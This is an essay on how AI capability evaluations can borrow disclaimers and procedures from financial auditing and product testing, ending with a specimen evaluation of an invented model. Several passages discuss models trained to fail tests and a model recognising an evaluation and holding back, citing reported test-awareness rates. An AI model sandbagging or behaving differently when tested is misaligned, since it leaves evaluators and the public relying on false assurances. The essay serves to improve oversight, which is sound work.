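A disclaimer of opinion is powerful in accounting because companies usually have to publish their audited accounts, and investors expect the auditor's report and recognise its wording. Most AI evaluations are voluntary, so an evaluator who declines to reach a conclusion may leave no public trace, and the developer can invite someone else. Evaluators could help by insisting, before they start, on the right to announce that they reached no conclusion. Compulsory audits, such as those Illinois will require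 from 2028, could do more, provided the public learns the result.

Brundage and colleagues would go further when a developer refuses access without adequate justification. They want auditors to draw an adverse inference, which means holding the refusal against the developer, and they cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents. This stretches the precedents somewhat, because under those standards an auditor who is refused access says less about the accounts rather than concluding that they are wrong.

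As with the locked warehouse, refusing an inspection is weak evidence of a problem if honest companies often refuse too. White-box access to closed models has been rare, so a refusal reveals little about any one developer. Refusals will become more informative now that OpenAI has agreed to let Goodfire study its models from the inside.

An evaluator can also learn more by offering a safer alternative. Suppose that one developer in ten is hiding a serious problem, and that 80% of these developers refuse to let the evaluator examine the weights. Suppose 60% of honest developers also refuse, because they fear theft. A refusal then raises the chance that a developer is hiding something only from 10% to 13%. The evaluator next proposes a supervised session on the developer's own computers, where he can't copy anything. If, among developers who refused the first request, 80% of those with a problem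 refuse this too but only 10% of the honest ones do, a second refusal raises the chance to 54%.

The percentages are invented, but the procedure seems fairer than holding a single refusal against a developer, because it gives honest developers a way to clear themselves. Brundage and colleagues also want an independent arbitrator for disputes over whether a refusal was justified. Until one exists, evaluators can at least report what they asked for, what they offered instead and what the developer replied.

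### Only the item tested

A laboratory that tests a kettle states that its results relate only to that kettle. In one respect, this disclaimer suits AI models better than kettles. Kettles from the same production line always differ slightly, but copies of a model checkpoint contain exactly the same numbers, so a result for one copy of the weights should hold for all of them.

However, an evaluator working through an interface usually can't confirm which checkpoint he is testing, and nobody is responsible for connecting his result to what customers use, as a manufacturer or certification body is for kettles. The weights are also only part of what is being audited. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer may send some users' requests to a different model, or vary the arrangement by time of day. A company may also have internal research models with wider permissions than anything it sells,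 so an accurate report on its best-behaved product can mislead readers about the company.

Even with the right model and the right settings, the test may differ from real use. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative "outside of the specific settings" of the test. This is less of a problem for a kettle, which will probably boil safely in a kitchen if it does so in a laboratory. Evaluators should still adopt the laboratories' disclaimer, since it is true and easy to include, but for a model it has to cover the tools, filters and instructions as well as the checkpoint.

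### Readers who did not order the report

A valuer can reasonably accept responsibility only to the bank, because the bank ordered the report and agreed to its limits, and a buyer who wants a valuation can order one too. The public doesn't have these options with AI. A school deciding whether pupils may use a chatbot didn't choose the evaluator or the questions, and it can't commission its own test of the developer's filters, so it has to use the published report or decide without one.

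Evaluators come close to contradicting themselves when they publish an evaluation to reassure the public and then tell the public not to rely on it. They may still have good reason to limit their liability, particularly if they are small non-profits that take no fee. But they should keep the liability disclaimer separate from the description of their evidence, and they can tell outsiders what the report is good for. The school would find it far more useful to read "This report may help you decide whether the model can assist a skilled hacker. It does not cover use by children" than a refusal of all responsibility.

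ISAE 3000 offers a better solution than a disclaimer. Brown explains that the standard separates the party that commissions an assessment from the party being assessed and from the report's users. A regulator could therefore commission the assessment on the public's behalf and decide which questions it covers, what access the evaluator gets and in what form the results are published. This would also weaken the developer's influence over its evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want to reduce that influence by finding ways to pay auditors that don't depend directly on the company they audit.

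### A specimen conclusion

An evaluator who borrowed the devices that work might write this about an invented model called Larch:

> Between 2 and 20 November 2026, the evaluator gave Larch, checkpoint 7, 100 hacking tasks through the developer's interface with the filters off. He did not see the weights or training data. He assumes that the developer supplied the checkpoint it named and had not trained it to fail tests. Larch solved 31 tasks and refused nine, which he counts as solved. He adds 15 more that it might solve with better tools. He therefore concludes that, as of 20 November, Larch was below the developer's threshold of 60. This conclusion lapses on 20 May 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the weights or the available tools, or if anyone demonstrates a method that lets Larch solve more than 15 additional tasks. He gives no conclusion about other checkpoints.

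A reader can check the arithmetic (31 + 9 + 15 = 55) and see that the margin is five tasks. But if she picks up the report in February, she can't tell whether it has already lapsed, because it won't show whether the developer changed the tools in December. She would need an up-to-date public register. Brundage and colleagues propose one that would show each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions.

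She also can't tell how likely the assumptions are to hold. If each of the two has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the other, the chance that at least one is false is still roughly one in ten. The wording would be the same if that chance were one in a thousand. Nor can she tell how reliable the allowance of 15 tasks is. It is the evaluator's judgement, and another evaluator might have chosen 25, which would have put Larch over the threshold.

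Larch might also have recognised the test and held back, even if nobody trained it to. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported test-awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. The evaluator had no access to Larch's activations, so he could only have looked for signs of recognition in what Larch wrote.

Finally, the conclusion covers only what Larch can do when someone asks it to hack. It doesn't cover what Larch might do unasked, what earlier checkpoints did during training, or which stronger models the developer is using internally. It also doesn't establish whether 60 was a sensible threshold. The developer chose that number, and a model that solves 55 of the 100 tasks may already help a criminal more than the reader would accept.
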